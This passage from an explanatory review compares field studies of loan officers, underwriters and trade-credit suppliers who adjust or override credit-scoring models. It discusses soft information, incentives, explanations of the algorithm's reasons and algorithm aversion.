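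The managers' changes also became more predictable over time. The algorithm's accuracy rose from 91.2% on 2010 ratings to 96.4% on 2018 ratings, perhaps because the scorecard improved or because managers relied on it more. Harding and Vasconcelos found that 14 of the 328 managers differed significantly from the algorithm's predictions, and concluded that a few individuals accounted for most of the deviations. But a test at the 5% level would flag about 16 managers by chance alone.

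The data contained only 359 defaults, which would have made it hard to tell whether the changes improved the ratings.

### Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement*, an experiment published in the journal *Management Science*, provides the most direct field evidence on explanations. It varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu, who researches information systems at Arizona State University, described the experiment in an interview with ASU News.

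The algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it. Seeing the factors made little difference to how often they disagreed with it, but they became better at choosing when to disagree. They refused fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more bad ones.

According to Lu, evaluators did best when they looked for contradictions in the algorithm's reasons. If the algorithm recommends refusing the bicycle shop but nearly all the factors it displays are favourable, an evaluator who notices this has reason to examine the case more closely, even without new information about the shop. This is close to the EBA's second ground for an override, that the model's logic is misleading for a particular borrower.

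Looking for contradictions can't reveal an error that comes with a coherent explanation, and Lu found worse decisions among evaluators who disagreed too often. The interview doesn't give the number of evaluators or the size of the improvement, so the gain can't be compared with those in the other experiments.

A related field experiment suggests that explanations work best alongside plenty of other information. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang studied evaluators at a large Asian company that makes very small loans. The evaluators' decisions improved significantly and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. An evaluator with a full file can check the explanation against it, which is difficult with only a few lines of data.

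### Why the results differ

The studies examined different ways of combining people and models:

| Study | Who decided | What people could know beyond the model | Pay and pressure | What people saw of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, trade credit | Supplier, starting from the model's limit | Orders, visits and conversations | Wanted to win sales | Score and recommended limit |
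| Jansen and colleagues, car loans | Either a person or the formula | Probably little, since loans came through car dealers | Pay per contract, plus pay for performance | Pricing guidelines instead |
| Chen and colleagues, small-business loans | Officer, after the model's recommendation | A half-hour interview | Number of approvals and, from July 2024, defaults | A report with the recommendation |
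| Harding and Vasconcelos, commercial loans | Manager, after the scorecard | The quality of a firm's management, for example | Judged on risk, with no sales role | Scorecard rating |
| *The Power of Disagreement*, loan evaluations | Evaluator, after the algorithm's recommendation | Details of the case | Not described in Lu's interview | Recommendation, with or without its main factors |

The car-loan and trade-credit results are compatible because people can rate borrowers less accurately than a model and still improve the model's ratings. Suppose a model uses ten relevant facts about a firm, and a loan officer knows four, three of which the model also uses. The officer's own rating will probably be worse than the model's because it uses far fewer facts. But if the officer starts from the model's score and adjusts it only for the fourth fact, the final rating reflects all eleven.

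The car lender's underwriters had to do the whole job themselves, including the part a formula does better. Chen and colleagues cite Liu's similar finding that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

The studies' results on difficult loans also seem to conflict, because the loans were difficult for different reasons. Compared with the formula, people did worst on the most complex car loans, but suppliers improved on the model for the firms that were hardest to assess. A car buyer with a past bankruptcy, several debts and an irregular income has a long record that is hard to weigh correctly. There is little data on a private firm with no public accounts or online presence, so a supplier who talks to the owner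 every week may know things that no database contains.

The Chinese results follow the same pattern. Officers did better when they had learned something in conversation, such as a family's willingness to help. They did worse when the borrower had loans from several lenders, a case that mostly requires careful work with recorded figures. A bank might therefore send analysts the applicants it has little data on, rather than those with the most complicated files.

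Better data will reduce the number of such applicants. In early 2019, suppliers could already add nothing measurable for private firms with a social media account. According to the presentation slides for Chen and colleagues' paper, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), an officer's soft information can add less when the model has 20,000 variables.

### How incentives change the value of an override

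Soft information is useful to a lender only if the person who has it wants to use it well. The car underwriters had a reason to keep risky loans just below the 125% limit, and the suppliers had a reason to be generous to customers their rivals also wanted. At the Chinese lender, a large screen in the meeting room showed how many applications each officer had approved that day. Officers who were behind their colleagues contributed less to profit.

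At the US bank studied by Harding and Vasconcelos, one group of employees looked for new business, while a separate group of managers set the ratings and were responsible for the risk. These managers downgraded borrowers more often than they upgraded them, whereas the Chinese officers lent more than the model recommended, and at lower rates. The banks, borrowers and models also differed, so incentives may not fully explain the difference. But the difference is consistent with the bakery bank's policy of letting loan officers propose overrides and having analysts with no sales target decide.

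In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to give the default rate of an officer's past loans the same weight as the number of approvals. Afterwards, soft information added more to profit. Most signs of favouritism or haste were associated with less harm, and a shared hometown was no longer linked to significantly worse results. However, officers had more difficulty with complex cases, and those who decided during the busiest hours now did noticeably worse. Perhaps they were putting more effort into each case and tiring sooner.

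The new policy applied to everyone at once, so other changes in 2024 could have caused these differences. The later loans also had less time to default. Still, the results suggest that banks holding analysts responsible for defaults should also limit how many files they review in a day.

None of these studies tested people and models during a sudden economic shock. The slider experiment covered one winter, and the car-loan data end in July 2019, before the pandemic. Khoei (2026) proposes that lenders keep human underwriters to guard against a model's errors when conditions change suddenly. The study uses the COVID-19 shock to compare automated and manual underwriting of car loans.

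### What the studies reveal about understanding

None of the five main studies measured how well people understood the model. *The Power of Disagreement* comes closest because it varied whether evaluators could see an explanation of the algorithm's output. It supports the supervisors' view that people make better overrides when they can see how the model reached a result. But people may see an explanation without understanding it, so a bank can't infer from this experiment how much its analysts need to know.

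The slider experiment suggests the opposite. Suppliers saw a score and a limit, and the platform offered them a webinar on how to use the slider. They may not have known what data the neural network used, yet their changes reduced late payments, possibly because they did best with firms on which the model had little data. For those firms, there was little risk of counting the same information twice, however poorly the supplier understood the model. The suppliers' changes made no measurable difference for better-documented firms, where their knowledge was more likely to overlap with the model's data.

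In the April 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that officers contributed less when they asked borrowers for hard information, meaning recorded facts and figures, that the model had already processed. The researchers treat these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, because they think the officers didn't trust the model to have handled the information properly. But some officers may not have known that the model already had the information, and so counted it twice.

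The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Officers who don't know what the model uses need a list of its inputs, while those who know but don't trust it need to see how often they were wrong when they disagreed with it. Officers may also have asked for more documents when a borrower already looked doubtful, in which case the requests themselves did no harm. The lender could start to separate these explanations by asking its officers, before each interview, which facts the model had already used.
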